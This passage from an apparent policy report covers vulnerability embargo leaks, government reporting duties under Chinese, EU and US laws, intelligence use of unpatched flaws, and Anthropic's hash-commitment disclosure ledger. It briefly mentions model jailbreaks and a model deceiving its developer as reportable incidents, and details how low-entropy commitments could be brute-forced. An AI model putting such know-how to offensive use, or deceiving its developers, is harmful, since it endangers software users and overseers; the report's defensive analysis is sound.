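Members could settle some of this by making an agreement before anyone sends out the patches. The agreement could define the evidence that ends an embargo, such as a successful attack on a server that two members have examined, and name a person who can be reached at night to decide. It could also require any member who wants to publish to give the others an hour's warning. An hour is too short for much testing, but distributors with finished packages could release them in that time.

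### How a warning lost its embargo label

The Hacker News poster, petecooper, was a self-employed consultant with no connection to PHP or the companies that had found the flaws. In an apology quoted by Tom's Hardware, the poster said the post was meant to alert people who plan their updates around PHP's four-week release cycle. The contact who passed on the news had told the poster it was not under embargo, and she had heard the same from her own source.

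If this account is accurate, the warning had passed through at least two other people before it reached the poster, and somebody along the way had given a definite assurance that there was no embargo. It isn't publicly known who that was, or whether the first person in the chain was on PHP's notification list.

An embargo label can get lost as a report is passed along, even when nobody means to leak it. An engineer at a hosting company reads a formal notice with the embargo in its heading. She tells a colleague that two bad PHP bugs are coming on Thursday and that he should keep the evening free. As a favour, he tells a friend at another company. When the friend asks whether it's secret, the colleague says he doesn't think so, because nobody told him it was. The bugs and the date were easy to repeat, but only the engineer had seen the notice with the embargo conditions.

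The risk grows quickly as the news passes from person to person. If each person had a 90 percent chance of passing on the restriction together with the news, the restriction would still accompany the news after three steps about 73 percent of the time, and after six steps about 53 percent. People are also likely to be more careful with a document than with a remark in a chat, so the later steps may be worse than the earlier ones.

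A non-disclosure agreement wouldn't have solved this, because it binds only the people who sign it. By the poster's own account, petecooper had agreed to nothing. The Traffic Light Protocol addresses the problem more directly. Under its rules, senders should put the label directly before the information, and recipients must get the source's permission before sharing it more widely than the label allows. But the protocol helps only if the recipient gets the original message and knows the rules.

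Some easy precautions only involve wording. The sender can put the restriction in the same sentence as the news, rather than in a heading, so that anyone who copies the news copies the restriction too: "Please keep this inside your security team until 14:00 UTC on Thursday: two PHP flaws need urgent updates." The sender can also include a sentence that recipients may repeat to anyone, so that people who want to help their friends have something safe to say. Xen, for example, specifies what members can tell their customers.

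The last person to receive a report can also check whether it is public. A CVE identifier with no public entry usually belongs to a flaw that somebody is still keeping secret, so the poster could have taken a few minutes to look up the numbers and ask PHP's security team before publishing. It would be sensible to treat any news of an unpatched flaw as restricted until the project responsible has announced it, whatever a friend says about the embargo.

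The same problem could affect bugs found under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Its partners now decide for themselves whom to tell, and each organisation they warn may have its own suppliers to warn.

### The suspected leaks from Microsoft's programme

The PHP post was apparently a misunderstanding. The worry with MAPP is that a member might deliberately use Microsoft's notices to help attackers, or pass them to someone who will. Microsoft has confirmed a breach of its agreement in one well-known case, and breaches are suspected but unconfirmed in two larger cases.

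In the confirmed case, Luigi Auriemma, an Italian researcher, had found a flaw in the Windows remote desktop service. Microsoft released a patch on March 13, 2012, and within days attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognised data from his own proof of concept in the code. In May, Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from MAPP, saying it had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Auriemma's data had served the same purpose as the marks that some companies deliberately put in their copies of a report. Without it, the code might have seemed to come from someone's analysis of the patch.

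In 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Microsoft had sent proof-of-concept code to MAPP members on February 23. The Wall Street Journal reported that tools used in a wave of attacks beginning around February 28 resembled that code. Microsoft released its patches on March 2. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking the code, but Microsoft never publicly confirmed a leak. The first attacks began in January, so a February leak could at most explain why the attacks spread so quickly just before the patch.

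The SharePoint case of 2025 is closer to the PHP attempt of October 17. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. At a hacking contest in Berlin that May, a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel combined two flaws to take over a SharePoint server, and the organisers passed the details to Microsoft privately. Microsoft released patches on July 8 and later said attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since at least July 7.

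Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the bug-buying programme that ran the contest, said Microsoft had notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought a leak from MAPP was the most likely explanation for the attacks. The patches were also incomplete, and attackers found a way round them before Microsoft issued better ones on July 20 and 21. Eye Security, a Dutch company, counted more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

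The dates make a leak plausible but don't prove one. The contest organisers had announced in May that someone had broken into SharePoint, and had named the kinds of flaw he used, so a capable group could have spent the next seven weeks looking for those flaws itself. To prove a leak, an investigator would need something like Auriemma's data, or records showing that a member had passed on a notice. Microsoft said it would review the matter, and had not publicly confirmed a leak when it changed the programme that summer.

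In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to MAPP members in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These members now get a more general written description at the same time as the public patch. This removes most of what an attacker could gain from a leak, but it also removes most of the benefit of membership, because these companies can no longer start writing protections before the patch is public. Their customers may be less protected in the first days after a patch, even if the company never leaked anything.

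Microsoft based the limit on a member's country because a member can fully comply with its contract and still have to give a report to officials.

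## Governments as readers of unpatched flaws

Rules China adopted in 2021 give a company two days to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in a product it supplies, and Microsoft limited what it sends to Chinese security companies because of them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required reports since September 11, 2026, but only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. AI laws in the EU, California and New York require reports of serious incidents, and those reports could contain details of a jailbreak.

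The table shows when an AI developer has to report under each law. Some entries are interpretations that no court has tested.

| Law | Bug in the developer's own product | Jailbreak of its model | Bug it finds in someone else's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Within two days, if it supplies the product in China | Unclear | The supplier must report; accounts disagree about the finder |
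| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it | Probably never, unless an attacker uses it to breach a user's security | No duty to tell the authorities |
| EU AI Act | Only after a serious incident | Only after a serious incident | No duty |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only after a critical safety incident | Only after a critical safety incident | No duty |

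### China's two-day rule

In *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*, the lawyers 段 and 解 (2021) list three groups with duties under the Chinese rules: suppliers of software and hardware, organisations that run networks, and people who find, collect or publish flaws. According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, a supplier must check a flaw, report it to the ministry within two days, fix it and inform users. If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must also tell that company immediately.

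Accounts differ on who else must report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* puts the two-day duty on vendors, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies it to network operators. Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government.

The ministry seems to read the rules broadly. An Alibaba engineer found the Log4j flaw in 2021 and told the library's maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not reporting the flaw to the government. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, take the suspension as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code.

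A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would have to report bugs in its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so the duty probably doesn't reach them directly. But if Claude finds a bug in a Chinese company's software and Anthropic reports it to the company, the company must tell the ministry within two days, even if Anthropic has set an embargo.

Schneier notes that the rules also bar researchers in China from giving details of a flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's manufacturer. A researcher could therefore tell Anthropic about a flaw in Claude Code, but might break the rules by using Anthropic's usual form, because it goes through HackerOne, a separate foreign company.

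### What the EU requires and who reads it

Under the European Union's act, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Within 72 hours it must describe the product, the flaw and the exploit in general terms, along with anything users can do to protect themselves. The final report, due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, covers the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and whatever the company knows about the attacker. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

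The act doesn't require a proof of concept or steps to reproduce the problem. Even so, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) acknowledges that a report could occasionally give an unskilled attacker enough information to build an exploit. It gives the example of a vulnerable version that differs only slightly from an earlier, safe one, so that comparing the two reveals the mistake.

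Companies file these reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA and one national incident response team, usually in the country where the company makes its product security decisions, can normally read a report immediately. That team then passes the report to the teams in the other EU countries where the product is available, and gives market regulators the information they need to enforce the law. A report about a product sold throughout the EU could therefore go to 27 national teams.

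ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows a company one main representative and up to 20 others. Each can open every report the company has submitted. They have to use a second login factor, but the company can't limit a representative to reports about one product the way Mozilla does with its security groups.

The first national team can delay passing a report on. It must first judge that sharing would do more harm than good and that handling restrictions, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, wouldn't reduce the risk enough. One of four conditions must also apply:

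- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or workaround within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the team has to share the report anyway.
- The report contains enough information to build an exploit.
- The other teams can protect people using only part of the report.
- The team learned of the flaw while acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties haven't yet agreed to release the details.

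A team can also withhold a report from another country's team if that team has suffered a break-in or seems unable to keep secrets. If attackers compromise the platform, a team can stop using it. The European Commission permits these delays but doesn't require them. Even for a compromised platform, the binding article says a team "may" wait, although the introductory text says it "should".

None of these delays keeps a report from ENISA. Under a separate exception for the 72-hour report, ENISA learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that someone has raised security grounds. This exception applies if the manufacturer states that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one EU country, that sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent high risk.

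### When an AI developer has to report to the EU

Finding a bug doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. The act counts a flaw as actively exploited only when reliable evidence shows that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Its introductory text exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. OpenAI therefore probably wouldn't have had to report the login flaw that Hacktron used, even if the act's reporting rules had been in force in July.

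*From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, makes the same distinction. A company that shipped PHP in its product could have known about PHP2Shell for weeks without having to report it. The October attempt on Amazon's decoy server might not have created a duty to report, since Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

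A company that learns of exploitation must report it, however it found out. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists customer complaints and media reports among the ways the reporting period can start. The duty to report continues after the company stops supporting the product.

The act covers software and hardware products, whether paid or free, and the remote services they need to function. The Claude and ChatGPT apps seem to qualify, as do at least some of the servers behind them. A service that customers reach only through a browser may fall outside the act. Jailbreaks don't fit the act well, because a person who persuades a model to explain something dangerous hasn't breached another user's security. Hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent and steals their files would be much closer to what the act describes.

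Anthropic has no duty to tell the EU about the bugs Claude finds in open-source projects, because it doesn't make those projects. But from December 2027, if Anthropic uses a faulty library in one of its own products, the act will require it to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. The reporting duties of open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, start at the same time.

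Under the EU act, manufacturers must also report severe incidents to European authorities within 24 hours. These can include an attack on a manufacturer's development or maintenance systems that puts users at greater risk, so the theft of bug reports could itself be reportable. The theft of information about unfixed bugs from F5, which customers learned of after 67 days, would plausibly qualify today. If it did, F5 would also have to inform affected users, though the act doesn't say within how many days.

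### AI laws and jailbreak details

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the act's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance. The code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

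The code also asks for an analysis of what caused the incident, including the inputs someone used and any safeguards that failed. If a jailbreak contributed to a death, the report could include its full text. Signatories also send the AI Office a safety report on each model, with samples of test inputs and answers, so the office might receive a jailbreak even when nobody has been hurt. The act requires officials to protect confidential information, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

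California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents are catastrophic harm, injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A jailbreak alone doesn't have to be reported. The law requires a short, plain description, so a developer could probably leave out the method even when a jailbreak caused the harm.

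SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The office may still share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to security and public safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. New York agencies can refuse public records requests for trade secrets and for information that would endanger people or computer systems.

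None of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the Fable 5 jailbreak, because nobody is known to have been harmed. Governments therefore still learn most of what they know about jailbreaks through voluntary arrangements, like the one Anthropic made after that case.

### Agencies that defend and attack

A government's network defenders want flaws fixed, but its spies may want some left open because the computers they are trying to break into run the same software. Sometimes one agency does both jobs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects sensitive government systems and collects foreign intelligence, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes undisclosed flaws as a strategic resource for both the United States and China.

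The United States handles this conflict through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. The interested agencies then try to agree on whether to tell the vendor about the flaw or keep it for government use.

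If they can't agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or police work. At least once a year, the board reviews the flaws the government has kept secret.

The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for quick disclosure. So if OpenAI sent the US cybersecurity agency an unfixed bug for help reaching the vendor, the bug should not go to the board. But the charter lets agreements with companies or foreign governments restrict what the United States can disclose. Critics point out that an agency could buy an exploit under a contract that forbids telling the vendor.

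The US government has released little evidence of how often it keeps flaws secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say whether it had used them first. According to an official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 it had already considered in earlier years. It didn't publish the number it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed.

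The NSA reportedly used one Windows exploit, EternalBlue, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone stole it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A flaw that a government keeps for its own use can therefore harm people much later, even if the government never targeted them.

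### How China uses the reports it receives

China's 2021 rules require the ministry that receives the reports to share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national incident response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners receive details of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found from public documents that these partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the theft of data from the US health insurer Anthem.

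State Security also has its own database, which 151 security companies supply under partnership terms separate from the 2021 rules. The companies employ at least 1,190 people who look for flaws and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported more than two and a half times that number to open-source projects. The comparison is loose because many of Anthropic's reports were unvetted, but it gives some idea of how useful an AI developer's findings would be to an intelligence service.

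Claims about what State Security does with the reports rest mostly on inference. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates whether the flaws its partners supply can be used in attacks. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The groups may also have become better at finding flaws, or Microsoft may have become better at noticing attacks.

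More direct evidence comes from 2017, before the rules, when the security company Recorded Future found signs that State Security had delayed publishing critical flaws in its own database so that hackers could use them. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack. The documents still justify Microsoft's caution, because they show that intelligence staff can get access, and a company shouldn't need proof that they have used an exploit before it decides not to share one.

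### The dispute over central repositories

Supporters of central reporting argue that one company sees only attacks on its own customers. A national team that receives reports from many companies can notice that the same group is exploiting several products, and can warn hospitals or power companies before the attackers reach them. EU teams can also alert users if a manufacturer fails to do so promptly. Manufacturers also have to file just one report, rather than one in each country.

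Opponents worry about collecting so many flaws in one place. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the EU's collection both a powerful defensive tool and an extraordinary target. The break-in at the Dutch disclosure institute shows that organisations set up to handle flaws can be attacked too.

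More than 50 security experts objected to the draft of the EU's plan in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that governments could use the reports for spying, and asked for an explicit ban on intelligence and offensive use. The final act exempts good-faith research, which they had also requested. But its reporting articles don't ban a national team from giving a flaw to its country's intelligence service. They limit the sharing of flaws that have no fix to those who need to know, which would offer little protection if a government decided that its intelligence service was among them.

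The EU's best safeguard is probably that it requires reports only of exploited flaws. At least one attacker already knows about each of these, so secrecy protects users less and a warning helps them more. The limit also keeps the EU's collection much smaller than it would be if the rules covered every flaw, as China's do. The argument for central reporting is far weaker for the thousands of AI-found bugs that attackers may not know about yet.

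The US cybersecurity agency's public list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares with the EU's approach, includes only flaws that have a fix or other clear remedy. This means the list contains no secrets to steal, but it also can't be used to warn anyone about a flaw that has no remedy yet.

The EU could also store less detail about unpatched flaws. In exceptional cases, ENISA is already told only which product is affected, the general nature of the exploit and that the rest is being withheld. If this were standard until a fix existed, a thief who broke into the platform would get a list of products to investigate instead of detailed reports. National teams would have to ask the manufacturer for anything more, which would slow them down when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. That delay might be acceptable for minor products but not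 for a firewall that thousands of hospitals use.

### The EU platform since September 2026

The platform opened on the day the duty began. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that it works only in English and has no automated interface, so staff have to enter each report by hand. The platform will accept voluntary reports in a later phase, so for now an AI developer that wants to tell the EU about a bug in someone else's software has to contact ENISA or a national team another way.

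ENISA says national teams, manufacturers and others tested the platform's security and usability before launch, and that it will review and retest the platform periodically. To avoid delaying urgent warnings, the platform lets a new representative file up to 20 reports before a national team confirms that they work with the manufacturer. This is sensible during an attack, but an impostor could use it to send false reports.

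ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how often teams have delayed sharing them, or whether any warning has stopped an attack. Its first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. If someone broke into the platform, the act would require ENISA to tell the national teams and the Commission, but that clause doesn't mention the manufacturers whose reports were stored there.

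The Commission also plans a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, according to *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026). Companies would fill in fewer forms during a crisis, but a fault in that system could expose or delay reports under all of those laws.

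## Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

When a company keeps its findings secret, the public has to take its word that they exist. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it said Mythos had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Garrity could find only one with a public CVE identifier. If Anthropic published the rest months later, outsiders would also want to know whether it had them in April or had copied them from someone else's advisory. Anthropic tries to address this with a public ledger of hash commitments.

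### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Anthropic uses a hash function called SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. To commit to a report, a company publishes the report's hash. When the report no longer needs to be secret, the company publishes the report too, and anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published hash.

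A commitment needs two properties. Hiding means nobody can work out the document from the hash. Binding means the company can't produce a different document with the same hash and pass it off as the original.

GCVE's *CWE-328*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists what an attacker can do with a weak hash function: recover the original input, find a second input that matches a given hash, or find any two inputs with the same hash. Binding requires the last of these to be impossible in practice, because a dishonest company could prepare both documents before publishing anything. With a sound 512-bit hash, finding such a pair would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Hiding is harder to guarantee because it depends on the document as well as the function.

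### What Anthropic commits to

The document that Anthropic hashes has fields for the finding's identifier, the project, a title, the kind of bug, its location, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Other fields hold the description, technical details and reproduction steps. For the proof of concept, the document contains only a separate hash, so Anthropic can commit to the file without having to publish it. Any field that Anthropic doesn't know, or hasn't committed to, contains the word "null".

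The public sees more of each entry as the disclosure proceeds.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the identifier, project and kind of bug, with a link to a page of details and the hashed document |

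One revealed entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), concerns Temporal, a program that companies use to run long jobs on their servers. A reader can check the entry by downloading the document, running SHA-3-512 on it with a free tool, and comparing the result with the hash on the ledger, which begins 6f200940. Text copied from the page would produce a different hash, because it has line breaks and spaces that the hashed version leaves out.

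A matching hash proves only that the fields in the document haven't changed. The page for libjxl, an image library, also explains that the bug occurs because the program reserves a fixed amount of space and then writes more than fits. But the technical details are null in the hashed document, which Anthropic includes in *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (2026). According to the description in that document, the program stopped with an error on a test file, and the output didn't show where the fault was. Anthropic may have known the cause when it made the commitment, but the hash is no evidence of that.

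Three other revealed entries, for ImageMagick, OpenSC and Ghost, have similar gaps. None of the five documents contains reproduction steps, the exact version of the code or the hash of a proof of concept. Anthropic dates all five commitments to April or May 2026, so later commitments may be more complete.

### Whether an outsider could guess the document

If a company publishes a hash of only the vulnerable project's name, and there are 10,000 possible projects, an attacker can hash all 10,000 names and see which one matches. CodeHawks' *SNARKeling Treasure Hunt* (2026) describes this mistake in a blockchain game whose secret "treasures" were small whole numbers, so anyone could hash the likely numbers and compare them with the published hashes.

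The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. CodeHawks recommends at least 256 bits of randomness. The company keeps the number and the report secret until it publishes them together. Before then, an attacker who guessed every word of the report would still have about 2^256 random numbers to try.

Anthropic's documents don't appear to contain such a number. Anthropic doesn't list one among the fields, and none of the five revealed documents has one. The closest substitute is the finding's identifier, which ends in eight characters that look random. They seem to be drawn from 32 symbols, the ten digits and every letter except I, L, O and U. If Anthropic chooses each character at random, there are 32^8 (2^40, or about 1.1 trillion) possible endings, which is few enough for a computer to search.

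An attacker may be able to narrow down the creation time, which the document records to the second. Four of the five documents have creation times within 55 seconds of each other on March 29, which suggests that Anthropic entered many findings at once. For other findings from that batch, an attacker might need to try only about 60 possible creation times, instead of all 86,400 in a day.

The table assumes that the attacker already knows the project and all the other fields, and can test a billion documents a second.

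| What the attacker still has to guess | Documents to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| The identifier and one of 60 creation times | 66 trillion | 18 hours |
| Both of these, and one of 20 kinds of bug | 1.3 quadrillion | 15 days |
| The identifier, one of 60 creation times and one of a million possible titles | 66 quintillion | 2,100 years |

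Most entries therefore depend on their free text for protection, and some have very little of it. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-T44WA684 · ImageMagick* (2026), the description, location and technical details are null, and the only free text is a 12-word title. That title names the faulty function, so it would have been hard to guess. The libjxl title, "Heap-buffer-overflow in libjxl", names only the bug type and project, but that document also has a description of several sentences.

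An entry containing only a title as plain as libjxl's would fall in the third row of the table. The dashboard lists other titles that plain, so one may exist. An attacker who broke it would learn which project had a bug and what kind of bug it was, which is much less than the full report but enough to know where to look.

Adding a random number would cost Anthropic almost nothing. It would protect only new entries, though, because anyone could have copied the old hashes.

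### What the commitment dates prove

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* dashboard said the company published a hash "as proof of possession" immediately after an outside firm validated a finding. The dashboard also said the hash made it possible to prove the commitment date. By November, Anthropic had replaced this with the more cautious explanation that the date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

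A commitment can show who found a bug first only if it was made before the bug became public. These are Anthropic's dates for the five entries, all in 2026.

| Project | Commitment | Patch | Public reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageMagick | April 5 | April 14 | May 20 |
| libjxl | May 7 | July 1 | July 8 |
| OpenSC | April 9 | March 29 | August 17 |
| Temporal | May 8 | April 15 | May 20 |
| Ghost | May 8 | February 18 | May 20 |

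In three of the five cases, Anthropic made the commitment after the patch. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) gives March 3 as the date of the report to the maintainers, more than a month before the commitment. The gap between patch and commitment was longest for Ghost, a publishing program. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR · TryGhost/Ghost* (2026) puts the patch 79 days before the commitment.

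The Temporal flaw was already in the public catalogue when Anthropic made its commitment. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of April 1, 37 days earlier. The hashed document gives March 22 as the date of discovery. That may well be right, but someone who had read the public entry could have written the same document, including that date, in May.

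The document preserves Claude's rating of the Temporal flaw as critical, which is unflattering to Anthropic because INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as low. If Anthropic now replaced the rating with a more accurate one, the document would no longer match the hash.

A commitment also proves nothing about timing until outsiders can see the hash. Garrity dates the ledger's publication to May 22, two days after the reveal date of the ImageMagick, Temporal and Ghost entries. Unless Anthropic had already published those hashes elsewhere, the public received the hashes and the documents together. The libjxl entry is better evidence, because if its hash was on the ledger in May, a copy of the page saved then would show that Anthropic made the commitment well before the July patch.

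Anthropic could provide independent evidence of the dates by sending each new hash to an outside timestamp service, which would sign the hash together with the time and see nothing else. Anthropic publishes a checksum with each version of the dashboard so that readers can compare the figures with its data file. But Anthropic controls both the checksum and the file, so a reader would need an old copy to prove that the company had changed them. Garrity, who has also criticised Anthropic for revealing findings late, notes that the ledger's dates can mislead because Anthropic updates it in large batches.

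### What the ledger gives away and what it can't show

The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. An attacker can see from it how many findings Anthropic has committed to, when it made each commitment and how severe the reported ones are. For instance, at least nine findings that Anthropic had already reported to maintainers have a commitment date of October 31, and both Claude and an outside firm rated all nine high severity. An attacker could watch popular projects for unannounced security fixes over the following weeks, but without the projects' names they would have thousands to watch.

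Nobody can tell from a hash whether the bug is real, since the hash of an invented report looks like any other. A dishonest company could commit to hundreds of guesses, reveal the few that turned out to be right, and withdraw the rest. Anthropic's rules make this partly visible, because the hash of a withdrawn finding stays on the ledger. By late August, Garrity had counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or about 9 percent. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public never sees the document. Anthropic says it may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong or already known, or because somebody edited the details, which created a new hash.

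Counting hashes can also overstate the number of bugs. Anthropic later merged the Ghost entry into another entry about the same flaw but kept the original hash and document online.

Commitments don't show what a company has left out, either. The ledger has fewer than a fifth as many entries as Anthropic has candidates, so outsiders can't use it to check later claims about most of them. Outsiders can sometimes spot an omission. In June, Garrity noticed that the one bug with a CVE identifier in Anthropic's launch announcement was missing from the ledger, and by November the dashboard listed it. He also found that in August the main ledger showed 82 CVE identifiers while a separate list on the same site showed 70, and totals can be wrong like this even when every hash is valid.

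The hash also doesn't change if a thief copies the report or Anthropic lets a thousand employees read it, so the ledger isn't evidence that the reports are stored safely.

Commitments could help settle disputes over duplicate reports in bug bounties. A researcher whose report is closed as a duplicate has to trust the company that an earlier one exists. If the company hashed every report together with a random number and published the hash on arrival, it could show her the earlier report and its number after the fix, and she could check that the report came first.

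### Proving that an exploit works

Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the flaw is real. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple version, the person checking the proof sends random challenges, and a bluffer has at most an even chance of answering each one correctly. The chance of bluffing through 40 challenges is less than one in a trillion.

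For Foldermill, the invented document library, the statement to prove might be "I know a document that makes version 3.8 write outside the memory reserved for it". The researcher translates the program and the rule it should obey into equations that check every step of a run. She then opens her malicious document on her own machine and records the steps the program takes. She proves that she has a recording that satisfies the equations and ends with the program breaking the rule. The checker doesn't see the recording or the document, or learn which function is faulty.

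*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) did this for real software, producing proofs of Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked private data from the encryption library OpenSSL, and of a memory flaw in the video program FFmpeg. Both flaws were well known and affected only old versions. The method is meant to help researchers whose private reports a vendor ignores. They could prove publicly that a flaw exists, to pressure the vendor without giving attackers the exploit.

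The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. The prover has to account for every step the program takes, so making the proof takes much longer than running the exploit. If it took 10,000 times as long, proving a one-second exploit would take nearly three hours. Someone also has to express the program and the rule the exploit breaks in a form the proof system can handle. Cuéllar and colleagues say this difficulty had restricted earlier proofs to a narrow range of programs and flaws.

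*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting artificial bugs in software for bounty hunters to find, and considers using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a planted bug exists. It describes the idea as attractive in theory but likely to raise many engineering problems with practical software. Anthropic would face these problems repeatedly if it used such proofs, because it reports bugs to hundreds of projects.

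Blockchain programs are a more promising case because all programs on a network such as Ethereum run on one virtual machine with exact public rules. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could publish fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after an attack, and prove that a hidden series of transactions leads from one to the other. If the money is gone in the second state, the flaw is real. The researcher has to choose a proof system that hides the transactions, since some produce short proofs that don't.

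A public proof of this kind would reveal more than Anthropic's ledger does, because it normally identifies the program, the version and the rule that the bug breaks. An attacker would then know that Foldermill 3.8 has a bug to find. A researcher with an unfixed bug might therefore show the proof only to the vendor or a coordinator.

Proofs that hide the finding are poorly suited to jailbreaks. Such a proof would have to cover the model's enormous number of calculations, which only the developer can access if it keeps the model private. It would also need an exact rule for what counts as a dangerous answer, which nobody has.

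*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that a secret program meets a public specification, rather than that it has a flaw. A developer might eventually use a similar method to show that its server code follows a stated security rule without publishing the code.

An ordinary audit would be a much cheaper way to check whether the findings on a ledger are real. An independent auditor could pick 50 entries at random, read the documents under a confidentiality agreement, check them against the hashes and try to reproduce the bugs. If one entry in ten were invented, the sample would include at least one invented entry 99.5 percent of the time. The six outside firms already do similar work, but Anthropic hires them and decides which findings they see. An audit would give one more organisation access to up to 50 unfixed bugs, so the auditor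 would need to store the documents as carefully as Anthropic should.

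## How long a report should stay secret

Access limits and encryption protect the secret reports a developer already holds. Disclosure deadlines began as a way to make vendors fix bugs faster, but they also reduce the number of secret reports a thief could steal, because each report stops being secret on a set date whether or not anyone has fixed the bug.

### How many secrets a deadline leaves

By Little's law, a result from the study of queues, the average number of reports a developer keeps secret equals the number it adds each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays secret. A developer that reports 20 bugs a day and keeps each secret for 90 days holds 1,800 secret reports on average. Keeping each secret for 30 days instead would reduce that to 600.

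The number of findings a developer keeps secret at once depends just as much on how fast new ones arrive. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. If the developer's findings also quadrupled, from 20 to 80 a day, it would be keeping 2,400 secret under the 30-day limit, compared with 1,800 under the 90-day limit at the old rate.

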